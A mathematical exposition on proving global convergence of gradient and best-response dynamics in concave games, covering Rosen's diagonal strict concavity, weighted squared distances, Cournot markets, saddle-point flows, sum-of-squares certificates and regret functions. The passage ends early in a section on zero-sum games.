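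Later papers often reverse the sign of the pseudo-gradient and use the term monotone games. With equal weights, a game is monotone if the left side of the definition is never positive, strictly monotone if it is negative for all distinct profiles, and strongly monotone if it is at most −μ·|x − y|² for some μ > 0. *Continuous-time Discounted Mirror-Descent Dynamics in Monotone Concave Games* (Gao and Pavel, 2019) describes Rosen's condition as roughly equivalent to strict monotonicity, but the two differ in the weights, which matter a good deal. Usage also varies. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026), for example, uses the name strong diagonal strict concavity only for the matrix condition.

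### Why there is only one equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium x*, no player's payoff slopes upward in an allowed direction. Sakos (2025), in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities*, proves this by following player i's payoff along the line from x_i* to any other allowed strategy x_i. The payoff is highest at the start, so its slope there cannot be positive. Multiplying by the weights and adding over players gives the equilibrium inequality,

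Σ_i r_i·(x_i − x_i*)·v_i(x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x.

Suppose y* is a second equilibrium. By the equilibrium inequalities, the weighted pseudogradient at x* has a nonpositive inner product with y* − x*, and the one at y* has a nonpositive inner product with x* − y*. The sum of these inner products is therefore nonpositive, which contradicts diagonal strict concavity. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) also credits this uniqueness theorem to Rosen. *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) notes that the argument also works on unbounded strategy sets, provided an equilibrium exists.

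An auction shows the test's strength and its limits. Two bidders share one unit of a divisible good, such as bandwidth, in proportion to their bids b₁ and b₂, and each pays their own bid. If the value of a share equals its size, the first bidder's payoff is b₁/(b₁ + b₂) − b₁. Altman and colleagues calculated G + Gᵀ for this game. Up to the positive factor 1/(b₁ + b₂)³, its diagonal entries are −2r₁b₂ and −2r₂b₁, and its off-diagonal entry is (b₁ − b₂)(r₁ − r₂).

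With equal weights, the off-diagonal entry is zero and the matrix is negative definite whenever both bids are positive. The only equilibrium with positive bids has both bidders bidding ¼. But if the second bidder bids zero, the first diagonal entry is zero, so the test fails at that profile for all weights.

Diagonal strict concavity fails when zero bids are allowed, which settles a question Altman and colleagues left open. Against a bid of zero, the first bidder gets the whole good with any positive bid, so the payoff 1 − b₁ is linear in b₁. The profiles (1, 0) and (2, 0) then make the left side of the definition exactly zero, whatever the weights. The equilibrium is still unique. A bidder whose rival bids zero would always gain by cutting a positive bid further, so no equilibrium contains a zero bid. Altman and colleagues proved uniqueness for any increasing concave valuations with a finite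 slope at zero, using a wider condition that compares rescaled bids instead of the bids themselves.

### The proof that the distance falls

Let x* be the equilibrium of a diagonally strictly concave game, and take half the weighted squared distance to it:

V(x) = ½·Σ_i r_i·|x_i − x_i*|².

Away from the edges of the strategy sets, gradient dynamics moves player i with velocity v_i(x). By the chain rule,

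dV/dt = Σ_i r_i·(x_i − x_i*)·v_i(x).

Call the right-hand side h(x). Diagonal strict concavity, applied to x and x*, gives

h(x) < Σ_i r_i·(x_i − x_i*)·v_i(x*) for every x other than x*.

The equilibrium inequality makes this last sum zero or negative, so h(x) is negative everywhere except at x*, where it is zero.

At an edge of the strategy set, the projection changes player i's velocity from v_i to v_i − n_i, where n_i is the part of the gradient that points out of the set. Since x_i* lies in the set, n_i·(x_i* − x_i) ≤ 0. The projection changes player i's term of dV/dt by r_i·n_i·(x_i* − x_i), which is therefore never positive, so dV/dt ≤ h(x) holds everywhere.

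This inequality also handles the jumps in velocity that may occur when a path reaches an edge. Because h is continuous, the proof of Lyapunov's theorem works on a compact strategy set with h in place of the derivative of V, so the equilibrium is a global attractor. On an unbounded strategy set, each path still converges if an equilibrium exists, because V is radially unbounded.

If the definition holds in a stronger form, with its left side at most −μ·Σ_i r_i·|x_i − y_i|² for some μ > 0, then dV/dt ≤ −2μV and the weighted distance falls at least as fast as e^−μt. Such a μ exists if the game passes Rosen's matrix test on a compact set and the second derivatives are continuous.

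The same reasoning covers games that almost have a potential. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (2025) considers games whose weighted pseudo-gradient is close to the gradient of one function u. If u is strongly concave with constant c, and c exceeds the largest singular value of a matrix that measures the departure from a potential game, then the game has a unique equilibrium, and the gradient flow with weighted speeds converges to it exponentially from any starting point. This holds because the curvature of u contributes at most −c to the relevant quadratic form, and the departure is too small to cancel it.

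The same calculation shows that the weighted distance between any two paths x(t) and y(t) of the flow falls, even if neither is an equilibrium. *A note on norm-based Lyapunov functions via contraction analysis* (2013) shows that when distances shrink at a uniform exponential rate, the length of the velocity vector is also a Lyapunov function, which is useful when x* is unknown. The argument also extends to large populations, where the state is the distribution of strategies. In that setting, Lahkar and Sandholm (2008) proved in *The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* that a projected flow converges globally to Nash equilibrium in contractive games, which they call stable games.

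### The quadratic game with a = 4 and b = −1

In this game x′ = 4y − x and y′ = −x − y. With weights r₁ and r₂,

dV/dt = −r₁x² − r₂y² + (4r₁ − r₂)·xy.

Equal weights leave the cross term 3xy, which is too large. For general a and b, equal weights work only if |a + b| < 2. The weights 1 and 4 cancel the cross term completely, so V = ½(x² + 4y²) and

dV/dt = −x² − 4y² = −2V.

V therefore shrinks by exactly the factor e^−2t along every path. At the profile (1, 1), the velocity is (3, −2), so half the unweighted squared distance grows at rate 3 − 2 = 1, while V, which equals 2.5, falls at rate 5. The level curves of V are ellipses twice as wide in the x direction as in the y direction, and the paths spiral inward in the same shape because the first player reacts four times as strongly as the second.

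The weights need not be exact. With ρ = r₂/r₁, the quadratic form is negative definite when (4 − ρ)² < 4ρ, which holds for ρ between about 1.53 and 10.47. In general, the condition is (a + ρb)² < 4ρ. If a and b have opposite signs, ρ = −a/b always works. If they have the same sign, the best choice is ρ = a/b, which works exactly when ab < 1. If b is zero, any large enough ρ works, and if a is zero, any small enough ρ works. A suitable ratio therefore exists exactly when the eigenvalues imply convergence to the origin.

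With more players, this agreement can fail, and finding the weights becomes a separate problem. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) observes that the weights must form a positive diagonal matrix D that makes DJ + JᵀD positive definite, where J is the negative of the pseudo-gradient's Jacobian.

### Different speeds and shared limits

Real players may not all adjust at the same pace. Suppose player i moves with velocity s_i·v_i(x) for some constant s_i > 0. If one divides player i's weight by s_i, the speeds cancel and dV/dt is the same expression as before:

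V = ½·Σ_i (r_i/s_i)·|x_i − x_i*|² gives dV/dt ≤ h(x).

If the first player in the example moves ten times as fast, so that x′ = 10(4y − x), changing the weights to 0.1 and 4 keeps dV/dt = −x² − 4y². The same rescaling of weights shows that a diagonally strictly concave game converges for every combination of constant speeds.

*Learning with minimal information in continuous games* recounts that Rosen studied the flow in which each player's speed equals that player's weight. The plain squared distance then works, since r_i/s_i = 1. Best-response dynamics is also a gradient dynamics in one special case, when strategies are unbounded numbers and player i's payoff is quadratic with constant curvature −c_i. The best response minus the present strategy is then v_i/c_i, so player i's speed is 1/c_i. If the curvature varies from profile to profile, so do the speeds, and the argument no longer applies.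 *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* uses Rosen's matrix condition to prove convergence of gradient learning and a separate contraction argument for best-response learning.

The weights matter more when players share a constraint, a case that Rosen's theory includes. Altman and colleagues describe players who divide a pie, where the only limit is that their shares add up to at most 1. Suppose there are two players, and player i's payoff from a share a_i is a_i − a_i²/2. Both always want more, so every split that uses up the whole pie is a Nash equilibrium. Diagonal strict concavity can't single one out through the uniqueness proof above, because that proof adds up inequalities that each hold when one player changes strategy alone, and going from one split to another requires both players to change at once.

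Rosen's answer was the normalised equilibrium. At an equilibrium, each player has a multiplier for the shared limit, which is the payoff the player would gain per unit if the limit were relaxed. In a normalised equilibrium for the weights r, player i's multiplier is λ/r_i, where λ is the same for all players. Here the multiplier is the payoff slope 1 − a_i, so the condition is r₁(1 − a₁) = r₂(1 − a₂), and with a₁ + a₂ = 1 it gives a₁ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂). Equal weights give an even split, and weights 3 and 1 give the first player three quarters. There is exactly one normalised equilibrium for each r, and the flow with speeds r_i, projected onto the shared set, converges to it, so the players' relative speeds determine which equilibrium they reach.

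### Circling in zero-sum games

The proof needs the strict inequality. Consider matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let p and q be twice each player's probability of heads, minus one, so that both lie between −1 and 1. The payoffs are pq and −pq, and the only equilibrium is p = q = 0. Gradient dynamics is

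p′ = q, q′ = −p.

For any two profiles, the left side of Rosen's definition with equal weights is zero, because the two players' terms cancel. The squared distance to the equilibrium is also constant, since p·q − q·p = 0. Every path inside the unit circle goes around the equilibrium forever, taking 2π units of time per turn. Unequal weights don't help, because the weighted squared distance V then rises in some parts of each turn and falls in others.

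Projection reduces the distance only while a limit binds. A path that starts at (1, 1) can't increase p, so it slides down the edge to (1, 0). There q becomes negative, so the path leaves the edge and follows the unit circle from then on. Every path that starts outside the circle ends up on it in this way.

The same exact cancellation occurs in any finite two-player zero-sum game, and Sakos works it out for rock-paper-scissors. These games are monotone but never strictly monotone. Best-response dynamics still converges in all of them, with a sum of regrets as the Lyapunov function, so the failure comes from gradient dynamics rather than from the games.

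### Saddle-point flows

Economists met this problem in the 1950s, when Kenneth Arrow, Leonid Hurwicz and Hirofumi Uzawa used gradient flows to solve maximisation problems with constraints. They let one player choose the quantities and another choose the prices that enforce the constraints. Such a flow has one function S(p, q), which the first player raises and the second lowers:

p′ = ∇_p S, q′ = −∇_q S.

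Suppose S is concave in p and convex in q, and let (p*, q*) be a Nash equilibrium, which for a zero-sum game means a saddle point: S(p, q*) ≤ S(p*, q*) ≤ S(p*, q). Take V as half the plain squared distance to it. Applying the tangent argument once in p and, with the sign reversed, once in q gives

dV/dt ≤ S(p, q*) − S(p*, q) ≤ 0.

The distance never grows. If S is strictly concave in p and strictly convex in q, the right-hand side is negative everywhere except at the saddle point, so all paths converge to it.

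Strictness for one player is enough. When S is strictly concave in p but only convex in q, the derivative of V can be zero only where p = p* and q minimises S(p*, q). At such a point the slope of S in q is zero, so q does not move. A path that remains in this set also keeps p fixed, so it stays at a single rest point. By LaSalle's principle, every path therefore approaches the set of saddle points. Each path converges to a single saddle point because its distance to any saddle point never increases.

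The simplest example adds a quadratic cost to the first player's payoff in the circling game, without limits on the strategies:

p′ = q − p, q′ = −p.

Now dV/dt = −p². This is zero on the line p = 0, but p′ = q there, so a path leaves the line at once unless q is also zero. The eigenvalues, −½ ± i√3/2, confirm that all paths spiral into the origin. Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, fails for every choice of weights because the second player's payoff is linear in q. The condition is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

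The example can describe a market in which a firm produces output p at cost p²/2 and sells it at price q, while an auctioneer raises the price when output is below a demand of 1 and lowers it when output is above. Then p′ = q − p and q′ = 1 − p. This is the same flow centred on output 1 and price 1, where the market settles. If each unit instead costs the firm 1, then p′ = q − 1 and q′ = 1 − p, and output and price circle the same equilibrium without settling. Constrained problems with a linear objective and linear constraints produce this second kind of flow.

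In 1960 Arrow and Hurwicz extended the convergence result to games with many players. Their condition, as stated in *Learning with minimal information in continuous games*, is that for every group of players, the group's total payoff minus everyone else's is concave in the group's strategies and convex in the others'. They proved convergence to the unique equilibrium when each player's payoff is also strictly concave in their own strategy.

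*Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation* (2019) weakens the curvature assumptions for two players by replacing distance with an energy. Take p and q to be numbers, for simplicity. Along the flow, half the squared speed changes at the rate S_pp·p′² − S_qq·q′², where S_pp and S_qq are the second derivatives, and S itself changes at the rate p′² − q′². So for any constant c,

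E = ½(p′² + q′²) − c·S has dE/dt = (S_pp − c)·p′² − (S_qq − c)·q′².

If S_pp < c < S_qq everywhere, E falls whenever the path moves, and every bounded path approaches the rest points. S need not be concave in p or convex in q as long as it is more concave in p than in q.

With this extra generality, the flow can converge to a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Let S = −p²/2 + pq − q²/4. Here S_pp = −1 and S_qq = −½, so c = −¾ works, and all paths spiral into the origin. But the second player wants S to be low, and when p = 0, S = −q²/4, which is highest at q = 0. The flow therefore leads the second player, whose payoff is convex in q, to the worst possible reply.

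### Restoring strictness

When neither player's payoff has any curvature, one can add some. Subtracting εp²/2 and εq²/2 from the players' payoffs in the circling game gives

p′ = q − εp, q′ = −p − εq,

and dV/dt = −2εV. Any ε > 0 turns the circles into inward spirals. Sakos makes the same change in rock-paper-scissors, where subtracting (μ/2)·|x_i|² from each player's payoff makes the game strongly monotone with constant μ.

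The drawback is that the added term usually moves the equilibrium, though not in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, where the even mix also has the smallest penalty. In the market with constant unit cost, the new rest point is p = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε²), q = (1 + ε)/(1 + ε²). With ε = 0.1, output settles at about 0.89 and the price at about 1.09, and the distance to this point shrinks tenfold every 23 units of time. With ε = 0.01, the error is about a tenth as large, but a tenfold reduction in distance takes 230 units of time.

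Discounted mirror descent builds the added term into the learning rule and leaves the payoffs alone. In the version that Gao and Pavel study, each player keeps a running score z_i of their payoff gradient, in which older information fades, and plays the strategy that does best against the score after a penalty:

z_i′ = γ·(v_i(x) − z_i), x_i = the maximiser of y·z_i − ε·θ_i(y) over allowed strategies y.

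Here γ > 0 sets the speed and θ_i is a strictly convex function. Without the −z_i term, this is ordinary mirror descent. With θ_i = ½|y|² and no constraints, mirror descent is gradient dynamics up to a change of speed, so its trajectories circle the equilibrium in matching pennies. With the −z_i term, the same θ_i and γ = 1, the dynamics become p′ = q/ε − p and q′ = −p/ε − q, so dV/dt = −2V. This is the penalised flow above run 1/ε times faster. At a rest point z_i = v_i(x), so each x_i maximises y·v_i(x) − ε·θ_i(y). When payoffs are concave, x is therefore an equilibrium of the game with payoffs u_i − ε·θ_i, not of the original game.

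The Lyapunov function that Gao and Pavel use is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent at another point. For θ_i = ½|y|² it is half the squared distance. Let x* and z* be the rest point's strategies and scores. If one takes the divergence in the scores, its gradient is x − x*, so along the flow it changes at the rate

γ·[(x − x*)·(v(x) − v(x*)) − (x − x*)·(z − z*)],

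where v stacks all the v_i. In a monotone game the first product is never positive. If each θ_i is strongly convex with constant ρ, the second product is at least ερ·|x − x*|², so the divergence falls whenever x differs from x*.

The divergence still falls if the first product is positive but at most μ·|x − x*|², with μ < ερ. Gao and Pavel call games with such a shortfall hypomonotone and show that discounted dynamics can converge in them too. However, a penalty large enough to cover the shortfall may remove equilibria of the original game. In the quadratic game with a = b = 2 on the interval from −1 to 1, μ is 1, so with θ_i = ½|y|² any ε above 1 guarantees convergence to the origin, the one equilibrium that almost every path of the original gradient dynamics leaves. At (1, 1) each player's payoff slope becomes 1 − ε, which is negative, so neither (1, 1) nor (−1, −1) is an equilibrium of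 the penalised game.

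## Find the weights, or a function that does not need the equilibrium

With two players, one can read off a suitable ratio of weights for the weighted squared distance, but with many players one needs a search, which a computer can do. The function also contains the equilibrium x*, which is often unknown. Several other functions use only quantities that one can calculate at the current profile.

Cournot oligopoly, the standard model of firms that compete by choosing quantities, is a good test case for all of them. Firm i produces q_i at cost c_i(q_i), and all firms sell at a price p(Q) that falls as total output Q rises. Firm i's profit is q_i·p(Q) − c_i(q_i), and its payoff slope is p(Q) + q_i·p′(Q) − c_i′(q_i). Two numbers describe how this slope changes:

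β_i = p′(Q) + q_i·p″(Q) and γ_i = p′(Q) − c_i″(q_i).

Firm i's payoff slope changes at rate β_i when a rival raises its output and at rate β_i + γ_i when firm i raises its own.

### The search for weights

Let J be the Jacobian of the pseudo-gradient. Its entry J_ij is the rate at which player i's payoff slope changes with player j's strategy. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the weights r_1, …, r_n on its diagonal. Rosen's matrix test asks for positive weights that make

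D·J + Jᵀ·D

negative definite. Suppose first that payoffs are quadratic, so that J is constant.

The entry in row i and column j is r_i·J_ij + r_j·J_ji, which is linear in the unknown weights, so requiring the matrix to be negative definite is a linear matrix inequality. If two sets of weights satisfy it, so does their average, because the average of two negative definite matrices is negative definite. This makes the search for weights a convex problem. Minimising the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, with the weights summing to 1, is a semidefinite program that standard solvers handle efficiently. If the minimum is negative, the weights that attain it satisfy the condition. If it is zero or more, no such weights exist.

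For a Cournot market with price A − Q and constant unit costs, J has −2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. Equal weights give

zᵀ(J + Jᵀ)z = −2·Σ_i z_i² − 2·(Σ_i z_i)²,

which is negative for every non-zero z, however many firms there are. This J is symmetric, so the game also has an exact potential.

Weights matter in a chain of three players, where the middle player interacts with both others. Let J have the rows (−1, 4, 0), (−1, −1, 4) and (0, −1, −1). The flow is

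x′ = 4y − x, y′ = −x − y + 4z, z′ = −y − z.

With equal weights the largest eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ is −2 + 3√2, or about 2.24, so the test fails. At the profile (1, 1, 1), half the squared distance to the origin grows at rate 3. With weights 1, 4 and 16, V = ½(x² + 4y² + 16z²), and the cross terms are 4xy − 4xy and 16yz − 16yz. What remains is

dV/dt = −x² − 4y² − 16z² = −2V.

This works because the network of interactions is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops. We give one player the weight 1 and work outward. Each new player is linked to only one player who already has a weight, so we can choose the new weight to suit that link alone, just as in a two-player game. When every influence runs both ways, these weights are the best possible, so if they fail, no other weights will work.

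Suitable weights may not exist even when the flow converges. If the rows are changed to (−1, 2, 0), (1, −1, 5) and (0, −1, −1), the eigenvalues are −1 and −1 ± i√3, so every path converges to the origin. Weights that work for a whole game also work for any group of its players while the others hold still, because deleting matching rows and columns leaves a negative definite matrix negative definite. But if the third player stays at 0, the first two have slopes 2 and 1, whose product exceeds 1, so the equilibrium is unstable for them and no weights work for the full game. A weighted sum of squared distances has no terms that capture how the third player stabilises the other two.

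In a closed loop, the last link joins two players whose weights are already set. Suppose the first and third players of the original chain also react to each other, with J₁₃ = s and J₃₁ = t. The weights 1, 4 and 16 leave a cross term s + 16t, and the matrix stays negative definite only if this term lies between −8 and 8. Outside that range, we need different weights that compromise between the three links, and these may not exist. For instance, in a ring where every link has slopes 4 and −1, the equilibrium is unstable, so no weights work.

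### One set of weights for every profile

If payoffs are not quadratic, J varies from profile to profile. A single D has to pass the test at every profile, because weights that changed with the profile would add terms to the derivative of V. For a fixed D the inequality is linear in J, so if every J(x) is a weighted average of a few known matrices, testing those matrices is enough. For example, suppose two players each have curvature −1, and the second reacts with slope −1 while the first reacts with a slope that varies between 3 and 5. Weights 1 and 4 pass at both extremes and therefore at every slope in between.

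In Cournot markets with curved demand, there may be no single D that passes the test at every profile. If all β_i and γ_i are negative at some profile, the weights 1/|β_i| pass there, but β_i depends on firm i's output, so these weights vary with the profile. Suppose five identical firms have constant unit costs and face the price A − Q⁵, and consider the profile at which one firm produces 1 and the others nothing. There β is −25 for the producing firm and −5 for the others, and γ is −5 for all. For z = (1, −¾, −¾, −¾, −¾), zᵀJz is 3.75, so equal weights fail. No other fixed weights can pass at every profile either. Because the firms are identical, every rearrangement of such weights would also pass everywhere, and so would the average of the rearrangements, which is equal weights.

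### Certificates from sums of squares

For polynomial payoffs, a computer can check infinitely many profiles at once by writing an expression as a sum of squares. Add −x⁴/12 and −y⁴/12 to the payoffs of the quadratic game with a = 4 and b = −1. The diagonal of J becomes −1 − x² and −1 − y². With weights 1 and 4,

−zᵀ(DJ + JᵀD)z = 2z₁² + 2(x·z₁)² + 8z₂² + 8(y·z₂)².

Every term is a square, so the matrix is negative definite at every profile.

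*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* automates this for equal weights. Let S(x) be half of J + Jᵀ, and let λ* be the largest value of yᵀS(x)y over all allowed profiles x and all vectors y of length 1. The game is monotone exactly when λ* ≤ 0. Suppose polynomials g_j(x) ≥ 0 describe the strategy set. The program looks for the smallest λ for which

λ − yᵀS(x)y = σ₀ + Σ_j σ_j·g_j(x) + terms that vanish on the set,

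where each σ is a sum of squares. The right-hand side cannot be negative at an allowed profile, so any such identity proves λ* ≤ λ. With a cap on the degree of the polynomials, finding the smallest λ is a semidefinite program. Raising the cap gives a sequence of bounds that never get worse and, under a mild condition on how the g_j describe a compact set, converge to λ*.

If S(x) is negative definite at every profile, some finite level therefore proves it. Monotone games without this property are rare because they lie on the boundary of the convex set of monotone games, and the boundary of a convex set has zero volume.

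No bound on the required level can be small for all games unless P = NP. The paper shows that deciding monotonicity is strongly NP-hard once a payoff may have degree three or more in a player's own strategy. This is because a game in which two players share the payoff f is monotone exactly when f is concave, and testing a cubic polynomial for concavity on a box is already strongly NP-hard.

The paper's examples are small. Certifying a two-player game with payoffs of degree 4, in which each player chooses a point in a two-dimensional simplex, took about 0.05 seconds on a laptop. For a random game with payoffs of degree 8, finding the nearest game that has a certificate took about 38 seconds. Current solvers can generally handle perhaps a dozen variables at degree 4 or 6, and each strategy coordinate uses two of them, one in x and one in y.

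The same program can search for weights if S(x) is replaced by half of DJ(x) + J(x)ᵀD and the weights are extra unknowns that sum to 1. It remains a semidefinite program because the weights enter linearly.

### The squared speed

Krasovskii's method, named after the mathematician Nikolai Krasovskii, uses the velocity as a measure of distance from equilibrium. Under gradient dynamics, away from the edges, the velocity is v(x), and by the chain rule it changes at the rate J(x)·v. So

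W = ½·Σ_i r_i·|v_i(x)|² has dW/dt = ½·vᵀ(DJ + JᵀD)v.

The weights that make the squared distance decrease also make W decrease, and W can be computed without knowing x*. In the three-player chain at (1, 1, 1), the velocity is (3, 2, −2), so W = ½(9 + 16 + 64) = 44.5, and it decreases at rate 89.

We can also use W to prove that an equilibrium exists, whereas the proof with squared distance assumes that one exists. Suppose DJ + JᵀD ≤ −2μD at every profile for some μ > 0. The weighted speed then shrinks at least as fast as e^−μt, so the path has finite length and converges to a point where the velocity is zero.

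At the boundary of the strategy set, we have to use the velocity after projection. The weighted distance between any two paths of the projected flow still shrinks. If we compare a path with the same path a moment later, this shows that its speed, measured with the same weights, cannot increase.

### The gap function

For best-response dynamics, the sum of what each player would gain by switching immediately to a best response can serve as a Lyapunov function. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017) use this sum, in a different algebraic form, in *A variational inequality framework for network games*. In their games, each payoff is quadratic in the player's own strategy, with constant curvature, and the others' strategies enter only through a term linear in the player's own. This covers Cournot markets with linear demand and quadratic costs.

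Take strategies that are single numbers, and write d_i for player i's velocity, the best response minus the present strategy. As player i moves, i's possible gain falls at the rate v_i·d_i. This is at least |J_ii|·d_i², because the payoff still slopes upward, or is just flat, at the best response. As player j moves, i's possible gain changes at exactly the rate J_ij·d_i·d_j. Adding everything up gives

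d/dt (sum of gains) ≤ Σ_i Σ_j d_i·J_ij·d_j.

The right-hand side is negative away from equilibrium if J + Jᵀ is negative definite. Parise and Ozdaglar assume a uniform version of this condition and prove convergence from every starting point. If only a weighted version holds, we can multiply each player's gain by their weight, because rescaling a payoff does not change the best response.

Suppose three firms face the price 100 − Q, have unit costs of 20, and start at zero output. Each firm's best response is 40, which would earn it 1,600, so the gap function is 4,800. All velocities are 40, so the formula gives an initial rate of change of −19,200 for the gap function.

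Without limits on strategies, and with curvature −1, each player's possible gain is ½v_i², so the gap function equals the squared speed (the sum of squared payoff slopes) up to a constant factor. The two differ once limits bind. If the first firm can produce at most 10, the equilibrium outputs are 10, 23⅓ and 23⅓. The first firm's payoff slope there is still 13⅓, so the sum of squared slopes is not zero, but the gap function is zero because the firm cannot raise its output.

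### The weighted maximum distance

Another method avoids squares altogether. Suppose there are positive scales c_i and a constant k < 1 such that, for any two profiles x and y,

max_i |B_i(x) − B_i(y)|/c_i ≤ k·max_i |x_i − y_i|/c_i,

where B_i is player i's best response. The best-response map is then a contraction, which has exactly one fixed point, x*. Let M be the largest of the scaled distances |x_i − x_i*|/c_i. Over a short time h, best-response dynamics moves x to about (1 − h)x + h·B(x), so M becomes at most (1 − h)M + h·kM. It therefore falls at a rate of at least (1 − k)M.

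If the slopes are 4 and 0.2, the best responses are 4y and 0.2x. With scales c₁ = c and c₂ = 1, the contraction needs 4/c < 1 and 0.2c < 1, so c must lie between 4 and 5. The best choice is c = √20, about 4.47, which gives k = √0.8 and a rate of 1 − k, about 0.106. The slow eigenvalue gives exactly the same rate. At (1, 1), x grows at speed 3, but its scaled size is 0.22, so M equals |y|, which falls at rate 0.8.

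If x* is unknown, one can use the largest of |B_i(x) − x_i|/c_i instead. Comparing a path with a slightly later copy of itself shows that this quantity falls at the same rate.

Scales are easier to find than weights. Let K_ii be the smallest curvature of player i's payoff in their own strategy, and K_ij the largest effect of j's strategy on i's payoff slope. Scales c_i > 0 work if Σ_{j≠i} K_ij·c_j < K_ii·c_i for every i, which is a set of linear inequalities. Parise and Ozdaglar use an equivalent contraction condition to prove that best-response dynamics converges in network games, without requiring quadratic payoffs. In one of their examples, a trend-setter influences the other players more than anyone else does. The contraction condition allows reactions of strength up to 0.83 in this example, compared with 0.57 for a condition on the network's spectral norm, which corresponds to equal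 weights in the squared distance.

This condition is simple, but K_ij leaves out the signs of the slopes. The game with slopes 4 and −1 fails the condition because the product of their sizes is 4, which is more than 1. In the linear Cournot market, each firm cuts its output by half of any increase by its rivals, so the scales would have to satisfy Σ_{j≠i} c_j < 2c_i for every firm. Adding these inequalities over all n firms gives n − 1 < 2, so the method works for two firms and fails for three or more, although the squared distance works for any number. For gradient dynamics, suitable weights exist whenever suitable scales do, so the contraction condition is never easier to meet than the condition on the weights.

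*A Lyapunov-Based Small-Gain Theorem for Fixed-Time ISS* (Tang, Krstic and Poveda, 2025) replaces the constant slopes with functions. Each of two interacting systems has its own Lyapunov function V_i, which falls whenever it exceeds g_i(V_j), a function of the other system's value. If g₁(g₂(s)) < s for every s > 0, then the larger of V₁ and V₂, after suitable rescaling, falls in the combined system. In the example, the two functions multiply by 4 and 0.2, so the condition is 0.8s < s, which holds. The theorem concerns systems that settle within a fixed time wherever they start, but earlier versions cover ordinary convergence.

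### Cournot markets with curved demand

*Global stability of unique Nash equilibrium in Cournot oligopoly and rent-seeking game* (Okuguchi and Yamazaki, 2008) gives a sufficient condition for a unique interior equilibrium to be globally stable in aggregative games, where rivals affect a player's payoff only through the total of their actions. The paper applies the condition to Cournot markets with a homogeneous good and to contests in which players spend money to win a prize. Hefti (2014) notes in *The relationship between stability and uniqueness in models* that the result concerns gradient dynamics and assumes uniqueness.

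The five-firm market with price A − Q⁵ has no suitable weights, but a different function proves that it converges. Suppose that β_i ≤ 0 and γ_i ≤ −g for every firm at every profile, for some g > 0. Let w_i be firm i's velocity under gradient dynamics. Since Q′ is the sum of all velocities,

w_i′ = γ_i·w_i + β_i·Q′.

Let U be the sum of the positive velocities and R the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones, so that Q′ = U − R. If U > R, total output is rising, so both terms on the right are negative or zero for each expanding firm, and U falls at a rate of at least gU. If R > U, total output is falling, and R falls by the same argument. If they are equal, both fall. So L = max(U, R) satisfies dL/dt ≤ −gL, and every path has finite length and converges to an equilibrium. The equilibrium is unique because a firm's equilibrium output cannot rise with Q, so the outputs add up to Q at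 only one value of Q. The proof still holds when firms reach the limit at zero output, since a firm that stops there only removes a negative velocity.

The function also works for best-response dynamics if every best response has a slope b_i between −1 and 0. The velocities then obey w_i′ = b_i·Q′ − (1 + b_i)·w_i, and g becomes the smallest value of 1 + b_i. In the five-firm market, g is never below ⅙, so all paths of best-response dynamics converge to the one equilibrium.

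The condition on β_i is essential. If three identical firms have β = ½ and γ = −1, each firm's profit is still concave in its own output, but J has the eigenvalue γ + 3β = ½, so the equilibrium is unstable. If γ is positive, the equilibrium among identical firms is unstable for any β, because a shift of output from one firm to another grows. Chuman's *Stability and Instability of the Cournot Equilibrium* reaches a parallel conclusion about an older condition due to Fisher, Hahn and Okuguchi. That condition does not always ensure stability, but if identical firms violate it, the equilibrium is unstable.

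### Choosing among the functions

With quadratic payoffs and a known equilibrium, the weighted squared distance to the equilibrium is the simplest choice. The same weights also work for the squared speed and, in games where it applies, the gap function, so finding one set of weights may be enough to prove global convergence of both gradient and best-response dynamics.

| Function | Flow | What the game must satisfy | Needs x*? |
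|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted squared distance | Gradient | One D makes DJ + JᵀD negative definite at every profile | Yes |
| Weighted squared speed | Gradient | The same | No |
| Gap function | Best-response | The same, and payoffs quadratic in a player's own strategy with the cross term linear in it | No |
| Weighted maximum distance | Best-response | Own curvature outweighs the others' influence, whatever its sign | Not if one measures B(x) − x |
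| Larger of total expansion and total contraction | Both | Cournot competition with β_i ≤ 0 and γ_i ≤ −g for gradient dynamics, or best-response slopes between −1 and 0 and bounded away from −1 | No |

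## For best-response dynamics in zero-sum games, use the sum of regrets

Best-response dynamics converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game in which each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. This includes matching pennies, where gradient dynamics circles forever. The proof again uses the gap function, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, but this time it doesn't require quadratic payoffs or strict inequalities.

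### The function

Let the first player choose x from a set X and the second choose y from a set Y, both compact and convex. U(x, y) is the amount that the second player pays the first. Assume that U is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. Every finite zero-sum game in mixed strategies fits, because U is then linear in x and linear in y. Write

Let M(y) be the largest value of U(x, y) over all x in X, and let m(x) be the smallest value of U(x, y) over all y in Y.

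M(y) is the best payoff available against y, and m(x) is the worst payoff to which the second player can hold x. The candidate is

V(x, y) = M(y) − m(x) = [M(y) − U(x, y)] + [U(x, y) − m(x)].

The first bracket is the first player's regret and the second is the second player's. Neither can be negative, and both are zero exactly when each strategy is a best response to the other, so V is zero at the saddle points and positive everywhere else. V is also convex because M is convex and m is concave. For each fixed x, U(x, y) is convex in y, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so M is convex. A similar argument shows that m is concave. The saddle points therefore form a convex set.

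In matching pennies, U = pq with p and q between −1 and 1. The best payoff against q is |q| and the worst payoff for p is −|p|, so

V = |p| + |q|.

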